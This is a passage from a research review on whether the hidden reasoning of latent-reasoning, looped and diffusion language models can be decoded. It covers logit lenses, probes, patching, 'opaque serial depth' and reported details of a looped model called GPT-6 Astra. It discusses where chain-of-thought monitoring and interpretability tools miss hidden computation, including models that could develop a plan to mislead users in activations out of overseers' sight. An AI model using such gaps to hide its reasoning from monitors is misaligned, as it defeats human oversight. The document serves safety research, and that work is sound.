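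In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the readable patterns come from feeding hidden states back into the model. Their main control was a version of GPT-2 with the same layout and gradual training as Coconut, but with fixed "pause" tokens in place of the thoughts. The model learns the embeddings of these tokens in training. It never feeds a hidden state back, so it can't reason by passing one thought to the next. If feedback produces the breadth-first pattern, the pattern should be weaker in this model.

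On the logic puzzles, the pause-token model, which has no feedback, showed the same pattern as Coconut: probability moved towards the right categories as the thoughts went on. When the researchers trained a Coconut model that kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages, it showed the opposite pattern. On arithmetic, the correct intermediate numbers appeared at the pause tokens more often than in CODI's thoughts. In every model, the order of the decoded numbers matched the order of the written steps less closely as the solution went on. The patterns are real, but they depend on how the model was trained and don't show that it reasons by feeding its thoughts back.

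Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts when testing the models. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| GPT-2 model | Logic puzzles | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, mixed training stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

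This confirms the early-stopping result with a different set of trained models. Removing Coconut's thoughts makes almost no difference on the logic puzzles, but it lowers the arithmetic score from 35.7 to 7.7 percent. That drop probably overstates how much of the calculation happens in the thoughts. A GPT-2 that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer immediately, without any reasoning, scored 16.8 percent. Coconut presumably scores lower than that without its thoughts because it was trained to use them, so removing them disrupts it.

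In the last row, the model unexpectedly did better at arithmetic when its thoughts were removed. This may be because mixing the training stages kept some fully written solutions in its training data, so the model may have written out the steps instead. Its score without thoughts, 39.1 percent, is close to the 41.9 percent that the researchers got from a GPT-2 trained on written reasoning.

Removal shows whether a model can manage without its thoughts, but not whether they have any effect when they are there. The researchers therefore patched activations from a run on one problem into a run on a problem with a different answer, and scored each patch by how much of the first run's output it restored:

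$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

KL measures how far a run's token probabilities are from those of the first run. A score of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means none. On the logic puzzles, copying the thoughts restored nothing. On arithmetic, in Coconut and CODI, copying all the thoughts together restored more than copying the question did, although copying single thoughts had only small effects. An auditor who copied one thought at a time could easily have underestimated their combined effect.

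Even on the logic puzzles, the thoughts could affect Coconut's answers. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in each thought to which the training loss was most sensitive and amplified the thought along them by up to 100 times. This flipped Coconut's answers far more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree, and that people should treat thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". But a hundredfold amplification takes the model well outside anything it normally computes, so the result shows what the thoughts could do under unusual conditions and is weak evidence about ordinary runs.

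The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that models need the hidden-state thoughts for arithmetic but not for logic puzzles, and the decoded sums fit the patching results for CODI. They disagree about how much a readable pattern proves without a matched control. Aswal and colleagues have the better case, because the best-known claim about these models, that they perform a breadth-first search, failed when tested against such a control.

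Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They report that continuous thoughts encode compressed but faithful versions of the reasoning steps, that the early thoughts have the most causal influence, and that editing thoughts while the model runs improves its accuracy without further training. The improvement is good evidence that the thoughts affect the answer, but weaker evidence that they faithfully encode the reasoning steps, because an edit can help even if the researchers are wrong about what the edited thought means.

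### Thinking by repeating layers

Coconut adds a position for each thought, which later positions can attend to, whereas a looped transformer applies more layers at the existing positions. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. It has a two-layer prelude, a four-layer block that repeats, and the coda described earlier. The prelude converts the tokens into vectors, which the block receives again on every pass, while the state that the block updates starts as random noise. With 32 passes the model applies 132 layers, though it stores only eight. In training, the number of passes varied at random around an average of 32, and the researchers sent gradients back through only the last eight passes. Huginn learned from 800 billion tokens of ordinary text, code and mathematics,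 without special demonstrations of how to reason in its loops. Because nobody trained those loops to replace written steps, Huginn is a harder test for the lenses than Coconut or CODI.

The two lenses described earlier gave contradictory readings of Huginn. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* ran the model for 16 passes on 100 short sums and decoded the output of each of the block's four layers. After the fourth layer, the plain logit lens gave tokens such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded the same state as the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". The paper suggests that the fourth layer differs because its output has to suit both the coda and the next pass.

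They then chose the more sensible layer for each lens and looked for signs of step-by-step calculation. In the sum $2 \times 3 + 1$, a model working this way should favour 6 first and 7 later. The researchers took 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and in which both results were single digits. On average, both digits rose quickly in the first few passes, with the final answer ahead of the intermediate result. Around the sixth pass the order reversed for most problems, which the researchers could not explain.

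This is only weak evidence that Huginn's reasoning is hidden, because there may have been little reasoning to find. Huginn answered 19 percent of these sums correctly. On GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, it had to answer without writing anything first and scored 3.1 percent with 4 passes and 4.9 percent with 32. More passes brought no further gain. When it could write out its steps, it scored 24.9 percent under the strict marking scheme.

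### A staircase of steps

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that requires many steps. The model is given the links of a cycle of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order, followed by a starting node and a number of hops. It has to name the node where the walk ends. Starting from 3, four hops might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. Each hop depends on the result of the previous one, so the researchers know what the model should have computed at every stage.

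Researchers compared a four-layer block that ran eight times with an ordinary 32-layer transformer. Both models apply 32 layers, but the looped one has 3.2 million parameters and the ordinary one has 25.7 million. At every layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict each node on the walk, then subtracted the accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels from its accuracy. They counted a node as readable if the difference was at least 0.5.

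On this task, the looped model was easier to follow than the ordinary transformer. In the looped model, the nodes became readable one after another, at roughly one hop per pass. A two-layer block with 16 passes also moved at about one hop per pass, while an eight-layer block with four passes covered several hops in each. The ordinary transformer learned the task only at a lower learning rate or with extra training signals at its middle layers. In the version trained at the lower rate, no node after the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and the intermediate nodes and the answer all became readable between layers 26 and 30.

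The researchers also tested whether the model uses the nodes they could read. They ran it on the same cycle from a different starting node, copied the resulting state into the original run partway through, and let that run finish. The model then completed the walk from the new starting node. In two of three training runs, this always worked if the state was copied after the second pass or later, and in the third, after the sixth or later. Copying a state from a run on a different cycle gave much less predictable results. If the state stored only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along the original run's cycle. This happened in only one of five training runs, so the state seems to contain more than the current node.

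Two details limit what an auditor could conclude from this. In one training run of the 16-pass model, the probes could read the answer by the tenth pass but never hops 2 to 7, so they missed most of the steps in a problem the model solved. The logit lens was even less reliable, following every hop in only one training run for each number of passes. Sesodia and colleagues think this may partly explain the poor readings of Huginn, where the researchers used lenses but no probes. Huginn's training may also have contributed, because it used a varying number of passes and ordinary text, which has no single correct value at each step.

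A third experiment supports the idea that legibility depends on training. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) studied a looped model with 30 million parameters that had learned 2,000 invented facts and answered questions that chain up to ten of them. The correct answer took over within a single pass, which came later for longer chains, typically the first pass for one fact and the fourth for ten. The intermediate facts never appeared when the state was read through the output matrix. Lam-Muir did not train probes to look for them, so they may still have been in the state in some other form.

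### What the output layer cannot see

In Lam-Muir's model, the state kept changing after the answer had settled. About 96 percent of this movement was the vector getting longer, which had no measurable effect on the output, although the movement had at first looked like continued computation. Lam-Muir withdrew an earlier interpretation that had relied on the raw speed at which the state changed.

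Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, explain how this can happen. Most language models rescale the final vector to a standard length before the output matrix, so the output depends on the vector's direction and not on its length. In many designs a pass also computes its update from a rescaled copy of the state, but it adds that update to the original:

$$H_{k+1} = H_k + B(\mathrm{Norm}(H_k))$$

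The states $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ point in the same direction, so any lens that includes the rescaling step gives identical readings for both. The next pass also computes the same update for both, say $(1, 0)$. Adding it gives $(4, 4)$ and $(7, 8)$, which point in different directions, so an output-based lens can now detect a difference that none could detect one pass earlier.

The training loss has the same blind spot, because it too looks at the state through the rescaled output. If $r$ is the readout and $r(\alpha H) = r(H)$ for every positive $\alpha$, then making $H$ longer leaves that pass's loss $\mathcal{L}$ unchanged, and

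$$\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L}, H \rangle = 0$$

Losses on later passes can still reduce the state's length, but this effect weakens as the state grows. Sharma and Vu trained looped models with 44 and 129 million parameters and four passes, with a loss after every pass. The average length of the final state reached 39,207 in the smaller model and 56,051 in the larger one. When they removed the rescaling from the output, the averages were 44 and 77.

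The vector also grew so long that updates of ordinary size barely changed its direction, which made the extra passes useless. The smaller model predicted text no better after four passes than after one. An auditor who sees four passes might assume four rounds of reasoning, when the last three do almost nothing.

A model could plausibly hide information in the length of its state, since the small recurrent networks described earlier stored a symbol's position as size. But when Sharma and Vu rescaled each state to the length it had after the first pass, the models' predictions hardly changed, so these models kept nothing important there. The problem also appeared only after the researchers removed a normalisation step between passes. Ouro has that step, and Huginn rescales its state at the end of each pass. The experiment shows a gap in output-based lenses, which probes on the raw state can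 check for with little compute. An output layer can discard other quantities too, but the researchers studied only length.

### When the model decides it has thought enough

Ouro applies its whole stack of layers up to four times and can stop early. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, and these match ordinary transformers with about 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. After each pass the model predicts the next token, and a small exit gate computes a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there. The chance of having stopped by pass $n$ is

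$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_t)$$

and the model stops once this exceeds a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 on the first three passes, the totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84. A threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two passes and a threshold of 0.8 after three.

Ouro learns to make a usable prediction after every pass, so an auditor can apply the logit lens without its usual assumption about middle layers. Zhu and colleagues also say that these intermediate predictions are more faithful to the final answer than a written chain of thought. But training pushes every pass towards the same next token, so some agreement between passes is likely however the model arrives at its answer. As with the coda lens on Huginn, the readings show what the model would answer if it stopped at that pass, but they show much less about why it would give that answer.

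*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) gives reasons for caution about also using the gate to measure how much reasoning the model is doing. In this kind of training, the gate's probabilities also determine how much the loss on each pass counts, so the gate shapes the states it is supposed to evaluate. The paper separates these two roles in small models that did modular arithmetic. A model trained with fixed loss weights for each pass, and stopped when its top answer was far enough ahead of the runner-up, reached 95 percent accuracy after an average of 1.4 passes. Models with learned gates needed 2.8 to 3.6. Fitting a new gate to the finished states of a gate-trained model didn't help, so the problem was mostly in the states themselves.

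The results were closer on Ouro. Across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the best simple rule was more accurate than the built-in gate in five and used fewer passes in seven. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) reports that Ouro's developers had found the gate best at every budget on one general knowledge test, with a rule based on changes in the hidden state only one or two points behind. The gate works, but an auditor can infer little more from a stop than that the prediction had become confident or stable.

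Early stopping also affects which hidden states an auditor can collect. If easy tokens stop after two passes, training a probe on states from the fourth pass uses only the harder tokens that continued. The probe's error rate may not hold for tokens that stopped earlier, and changing the gate's threshold changes which tokens reach the fourth pass.

### What follows for larger models

These experiments show that hidden reasoning can in principle be read. Logit lenses, probes and patching all recovered unwritten intermediate steps, and in some models those steps affected the answer. But the most closely examined models had between about 3 million and 1 billion parameters, and none of the experiments used a system close to GPT-6 Astra in ability.

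The only direct comparison of model sizes gave mixed results. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to Llama, which is roughly ten times larger, the share of verified solutions changed by at most 8 percentage points in CODI but fell by as much as 49 in Coconut. The larger Coconut model also needed far fewer of its thoughts, so it may have done more of the computation while reading the question, a stage this method doesn't cover.

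Training on written solutions may matter more than size. Coconut and CODI both learn to replace reasoning that people can read, which makes their vectors more likely to resemble words and numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their results may be a product of this, and that the same tools could fail on models that learn to reason in hidden states from the start. The poor readings of Huginn fit that warning, although its weak arithmetic makes the comparison unfair. The staircase in *Inside the Loop* is a partial counterexample, because that model was not trained on its intermediate steps. However, it was trained on walks of every length, so each intermediate node was also the right answer to a shorter question it had learned to answer.

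All the successful decoding also relied on knowing what a step would look like. The program that works without a reference solution needs whole numbers that occupy one token each and appear only once in a problem, and only 460 of the 1,319 test problems qualified. It confirms a step by changing a number and predicting the result. To confirm a plan to mislead a user this way, an auditor would first have to guess the plan and then work out how it should change with the prompt. The program was also least successful on wrong answers, where the model had departed from the expected solution. An auditor looking for misbehaviour is mostly interested in departures from what people expect.

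## How much reasoning can a model do out of sight?

Hidden steps that an auditor can't decode matter more when a model can take many of them in a row. An ordinary transformer has to produce text after one pass through its layers. Other designs can reason for much longer before they do, and researchers have recently begun to measure how long.

### Counting the steps between readable words

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation the model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a token of its chain of thought. This length counts only operations that must happen in sequence because each needs the result of the one before, not the billions of multiplications a network does in parallel.

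The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, don't simply count layers, because it is often unclear what a layer is. They borrow a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. First they draw the network as a circuit, a graph without cycles in which each gate does one simple operation on one or two numbers. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. Many circuits compute the same function $f$, so they take the shallowest:

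$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

Here $P$ is a path through the circuit $C$, and the number of gates in $C$ can be at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that limit, any network, however long it reasons, could be written as a fairly shallow circuit that looks up stored answers in a giant table.

Calculating a circuit's opaque serial depth requires marking the nodes that people can interpret, usually the prompt and the emitted tokens. Each marked node is a function of the marked nodes before it, and the opaque serial depth is the largest depth among these functions.

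For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes three steps, which leave four sums, then two, then one. A neuron that multiplies eight inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a nonlinear function takes $1 + 3 + 1 = 5$ steps. With sixteen inputs it takes six. Making a network wider therefore adds very little depth, while each extra layer adds all of its own steps.

For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model's depth is $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$ for $T$ tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. These figures are upper bounds, since nobody knows how to find the shallowest possible circuit.

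### Deciding what counts as readable

The result can depend heavily on which nodes are marked. DiffusionGemma is a diffusion language model that revises a block of text over many steps. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary Gemma model if people can't interpret what passes between the steps, and 1.1 times if they can.

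Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at the safety organisation Redwood Research (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for deciding which nodes count as readable, which developers can apply before they train a model. The model must have learned to produce human-understandable material at the node during pretraining, and the node must output only tokens that got their meaning in that way. Nobody can have altered the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, and training must not send gradients back through the node. An ordinary chain of thought meets these conditions, but Coconut's continuous thoughts don't, because they are vectors and training sends gradients through them.

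Sheffield and colleagues call the result NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node-separated". For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, a residual stream of width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, it is roughly

$$L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

Their circuits allow more powerful gates than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the depths they calculate are lower. By this method, the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the earlier figure. A depth is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated. Sheffield and colleagues recommend stating the depth of a model with a secret design as a multiple of a public model's depth.

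By design, NLS depth does not depend on how clear the text actually is. If further training turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, its NLS depth stays the same. A low value means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but people may not be able to follow it.

The measure can also overstate hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, runs two long rescaling procedures in each of its 61 layers. Each procedure adds about 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. They work on only 16 numbers at a time and contain nothing the model has learned, so they can't contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their definition. But leaving the procedures out shortens the longest path by only a quarter, so the flaw is small compared with the differences between designs.

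### One model in three designs

An ordinary transformer with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context window of 32,768 tokens has an NLS depth of 2,560, because each layer contributes $4 \times 12 + 15 + 17 = 80$ steps. The depth is the same whether the model writes ten tokens or ten thousand, because the computation passes through readable text at every token.

If the model runs its whole stack of layers four times before it emits a token, the depth rises fourfold to 10,240. That depth still doesn't build up from one token to the next if each pass has its own cache, the store of keys and values that attention keeps for earlier tokens. The second pass at a new token can then look back only at what the second pass computed at earlier tokens. Information can move to later tokens and later passes, but it can return to the first pass only through an emitted token.

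Separate caches use a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues described a version of Huginn in which passes share cache space and later passes overwrite what earlier ones stored. Suppose all four passes in the example share one cache. When the first pass at a new token attends to the previous token, it reads the keys and values that the fourth pass stored. Hidden information has then moved from the fourth pass to the first without going through text, and it can go through three more passes before the next token reads it. After 1,000 generated tokens, the longest hidden chain has about $4 + 999 \times 3 = 3{,}001$ passes.

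| Design | Depth for one generated token | Depth over 1,000 generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Four loops, separate caches | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Four loops, one shared cache | 10,240 | About 7.7 million |

So the number of loops alone doesn't determine how deep a looped model is. Sheffield and colleagues also conclude that depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens when passes share a cache. But the table lists the longest chain each design permits, and a model might never learn to use most of it.

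One might expect Mamba to resemble the last row, since its state passes from token to token without becoming text. But its update only multiplies the old state and adds something to it, and two such updates in a row are equivalent to a single update of the same form:

$$a_2(a_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

A circuit can merge Mamba's updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, getting through 1,024 updates in ten rounds. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. Older recurrent designs like the GRU have no such shortcut, because they apply a nonlinear function to the state at every token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a bound for recurrent networks in general that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Coconut's depth grows with the number of thoughts, so 1,000 consecutive thoughts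 would make it 1,000 times as deep as a single pass.

### What the extra depth could compute

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the circuits that solve them must grow as the input gets longer. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with polynomially many gates. The gates can take any number of inputs and compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers without writing out intermediate steps. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that common state space models, including Mamba, have the same limit. Mamba's running state therefore gives it no advantage over a transformer on long chains of dependent steps, at least by this standard.

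Looping changes that if the number of loops can grow with the input. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer that repeats a block about $\log_2 n$ times on an input of size $n$ can decide whether a path connects two nodes in a network. The model starts by recording which nodes are directly linked. In each later round, it records a connection from $i$ to $j$ if it has already recorded connections from $i$ to some node $k$ and from $k$ to $j$. The rounds cover paths of up to 2 links, then 4, then 8, so seven rounds are enough for 128 nodes.

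The construction uses $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers, which is 32 for a network of 128 nodes and 80 for one of about 2 billion. It also needs roughly $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, so the larger case is impractical. Training may not produce a method this efficient. In *Inside the Loop*, the looped model that followed a walk through numbered nodes mostly advanced one hop per pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that logarithmic looping is enough to track a state through a long series of updates, and tested how well ordinary transformers learn to do this. The models read a list of rearrangements of five objects and had to give the combined result after each one. The researchers trained models with 6 to 24 layers and recorded the longest list that each could handle with at least 95 percent accuracy. The best fit was

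$$\text{layers} = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

so about five extra layers doubled the length. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven items. If the formula continued to hold beyond the models tested, going from 24 to 48 layers would take the limit from around 300 items to around 10,000. On a task like this, twice the depth allows far more than twice the hidden work.

Written steps are less powerful than loops when there are few of them. A model that writes only about $\log n$ tokens stays in TC⁰, roughly because a wide, shallow circuit can check every possible chain of that length at once. But Merrill and Sabharwal showed in earlier work that a transformer with polynomially many written steps reaches P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

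| Design | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| Transformer or Mamba, answering at once | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| A fixed number of loops | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ written steps | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ loops | State tracking and network paths; nothing beyond TC¹, the version of TC⁰ with logarithmic depth |
| Polynomially many written steps | All of P |

The second row matters most for current models. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that any procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times stays in TC⁰, whether that number is four or four hundred. These complexity classes therefore can't show whether a particular loop count is safe. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows more generally that when the number of loops grows with the input, circuit depth grows at most in proportion to the number of loops.

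### Which of these limits are proved?

The entries in the table are theorems, but they show a difference between the designs only if the classes themselves differ. The relevant classes form a chain:

$$\mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{NL} \subseteq \mathrm{TC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{NC} \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

The hardest state-tracking problems are among the hardest in NC¹, and finding paths in a network is among the hardest problems in NL. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ and that NC is smaller than P. If TC⁰ equals NC¹, shallow circuits exist for state tracking. If NC equals P, the limits on what looping can add would be much weaker.

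AI systems have recently settled several famous questions close to these. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* on 25 November that OpenAI and Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. P ≠ NP was still unproved, though Aaronson now expects a proof soon. None of the results in that post separates TC⁰ from NC¹, and that question still seems to be open in early December 2026, though it may not stay open for long at the current pace.

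He and colleagues rely on the same assumption. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach on it, and they take the ceiling for combining the rearrangements of five objects to be chance, or 1 in 60. That problem is in NC¹, so proving unconditionally that no TC⁰ circuit beats chance on it would also prove that the two classes differ. The assumption isn't needed in the version of their theory where the model's numbers have constant precision, because the circuits are weaker.

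Their experiments don't depend on any of this. Small transformers that had learned to write out the running result solved the rearrangement task at every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the written steps and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Without their written reasoning, open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems. As with Coconut, part of the drop may come from disrupting a model that normally answers with its reasoning in view. Still, these ordinary models do most of their work on hard mathematics in text, whereas Coconut lost almost nothing on the logic puzzles without its thoughts.

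### The case of GPT-6 Astra

The question became practical shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra was a looped transformer with a design similar to Huginn's. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay written the next day, adds that OpenAI was reportedly limiting its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

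Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting" and said that the depth of the computation graph of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not say whether Astra loops its layers.

After the release, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but that greater depth could be an important part of it. Other causes are possible. Pachocki had already warned that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons that don't depend on architecture, and ordinary training can make a model's text less informative without adding layers.

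The factor of two is relative to a model from 2023. Open models have hardly become deeper since then, and OpenAI's own models may have become shallower before Astra. Sheffield and colleagues therefore think it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They estimate that the depth of ordinary transformers has been growing by about 22 percent a year, so a doubling would equal three or four years of growth in one release.

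OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to know whether Astra loops, how many passes it makes, or whether it could make more. The essay's guess of three or four loops is inferred only from Pachocki's statement. That statement leaves open whether OpenAI measured depth for one token or for a whole answer. If it measured depth for one token, the figure would not rule out a shared cache, although there is no public evidence that Astra has one.

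### Is a short loop anything new?

The most reassuring argument about Astra is that a short loop is just another way to build a deep network. A pseudonymous commentator quoted in the essay, thebes, argued that running 32 layers twice makes a model no harder to monitor than running 64 different layers once. The evidence supports this, since the looped model in *Inside the Loop* was easier to follow than an ordinary transformer that applied the same number of layers. Reusing weights also limits what the model can do on each pass.

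Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, objected that the number of loops might be easy to adjust. To make an ordinary model twice as deep, a developer has to train a new one, at considerable expense. With a looped model, the developer may be able to increase the number of loops with little or no further training. Greenblatt therefore asked whether OpenAI could already run Astra at much greater depth and get better results, whether its hidden reasoning had improved faster than the trend, and whether the new design would naturally lead to further increases.

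The evidence on whether more loops would help is mixed. Huginn can run with 64 loops, twice its training average, but its arithmetic stopped improving well before that. Later models have used fewer: four in Ouro, and two in Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026. The essay also cites a study in which plain looped transformers got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilised version trained with up to twelve. Its author took these figures from an AI-written summary and had not read most of the papers, so they warrant some caution. If this pattern holds, developers will not be in a hurry to build models with hundreds of loops. But all these models are far smaller than Astra, and developers keep finding ways to keep models stable over more loops.

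The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a more basic objection. Experts in circuit complexity had told Irving that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low, and that with a depth in the hundreds "this is a fake bound". The essay takes Irving to mean hundreds of layers, since all current models exceed a hundred individual operations.

Irving's objection is hard to answer from theory. The same 32 layers that can't handle networks of every size can in principle handle one with 128 nodes, and a scheme to deceive someone may have far fewer steps than that. Proposed thresholds are also hard to compare, because serial operations can be counted in different ways. Fabien Roger once suggested that a model mainly relies on text if it performs no more than 100,000 serial operations without producing readable words. Roger counted about 400 operations for one pass of GPT-3, which would allow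 250 loops. The Redwood formula gives about 8,000 for GPT-3's 96 layers, which would allow only twelve loops.

A model's performance without written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how much it can reason out of sight than its depth is. The essay refers to a study of the longest tasks models can complete without written reasoning, where a task's length is the time people need to do it. The study found that models needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the task length. If this held in general, doubling the depth would lengthen the tasks about sixfold. The researchers had little confidence in the exact figure, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers. Still, the finding is consistent with the results on state tracking.

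Such tests have problems of their own. Models may not use their full ability when they have to answer at once, and fine-tuning them to do so can give them abilities they didn't have before. Developers also can't run the tests until they have trained the model. Depth is known at the design stage, when the model is easiest to change, so Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report it alongside the tests.

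### What deeper hidden reasoning demands of interpretability

Many dangerous things a model might do involve developing a plan and revising it over many steps. Sheffield and colleagues argue that a model with little hidden depth has to do much of this in its chain of thought, where people have a chance of noticing it. A model with more hidden depth could do more of it in its activations. Researchers would then have to find the plan with interpretability tools, which now mostly supplement reading the chain of thought.

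Interpretability tools would also have to decode longer chains of hidden reasoning. Suppose a tool reads each hidden step correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent. It would get every step right in 86 percent of 3-step chains, 60 percent of 10-step chains and only 8 percent of 50-step chains. An auditor who only wants to know whether a forbidden idea appears somewhere in the chain doesn't need a perfect reading. But with more steps, the auditor has more activations to search and more chances of a false alarm, and the text has no sentence to suggest where to start.

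Sheffield and colleagues expect the individual steps to become harder to read as well. They predict that models with a lot of hidden depth will follow several lines of thought at once and use concepts that people don't have. No experiment has tested this in a large model. Researchers could follow the steps of some small looped models, which is some evidence against the prediction, but those models were doing tasks with one correct value at each step, which leaves little room for unfamiliar concepts.

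Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an interpretable node is only a snapshot of the computation. A written chain of thought often explains how one step leads to the next, because models learn from people's written reasoning, which does the same. Decoded activations don't include that explanation. If a model never writes down its long reasoning, researchers will also lack worked solutions like the ones they used to check their readings of Coconut and CODI.

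## What changes when text is written in parallel or the weights keep changing?

DiffusionGemma revises a whole block of text over many steps instead of writing from left to right, which is why its opaque serial depth depends so heavily on what people can read. Anyone who examines its activations has to choose a step as well as a layer and a position. Other designs change some of their own weights during use, so the network may have changed since researchers fitted a probe to it.

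### Filling in a masked text

LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, and Dream, with 7 billion, are two of the most studied diffusion language models. Their training hides a random share $t$ of the tokens in a passage behind a mask token, and the model learns to recover the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p(x_i \mid x_t)\right]$$

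Here $x_t$ is the partly masked passage. To answer a prompt, the model starts from a row of masks. At each step it predicts every masked token, the software keeps some of the predictions, and the other positions stay masked. A four-token answer about the capital of France might develop like this:

| After step | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mask | mask | mask | mask |
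| 1 | mask | mask | Paris | mask |
| 2 | mask | is | Paris | . |
| 3 | It | is | Paris | . |

An ordinary transformer computes one activation for "Paris" at layer 20 and never revises it. Here the model runs three times, so position 3 has three activations at layer 20. In the first run the position holds a mask, and in the other two it holds "Paris" with different neighbours. A feature may be active in one run and inactive in the next.

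The activations also reflect how much of the answer has been written. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate from a single activation how much of the answer was filled in. At every layer of LLaDA, the probes explained more than half of the variance. The researchers then replaced the average activation for the current stage with the average for another stage. In late layers, using the average for a later stage made the model more confident, and using one for an earlier stage made it less confident. In early layers the swap had little effect, because later layers mostly corrected it. These models don't receive the step number as input, so they must infer it from the text. A probe fitted on half-finished answers may therefore be inaccurate on nearly blank ones.

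### Dictionaries and circuits in diffusion models

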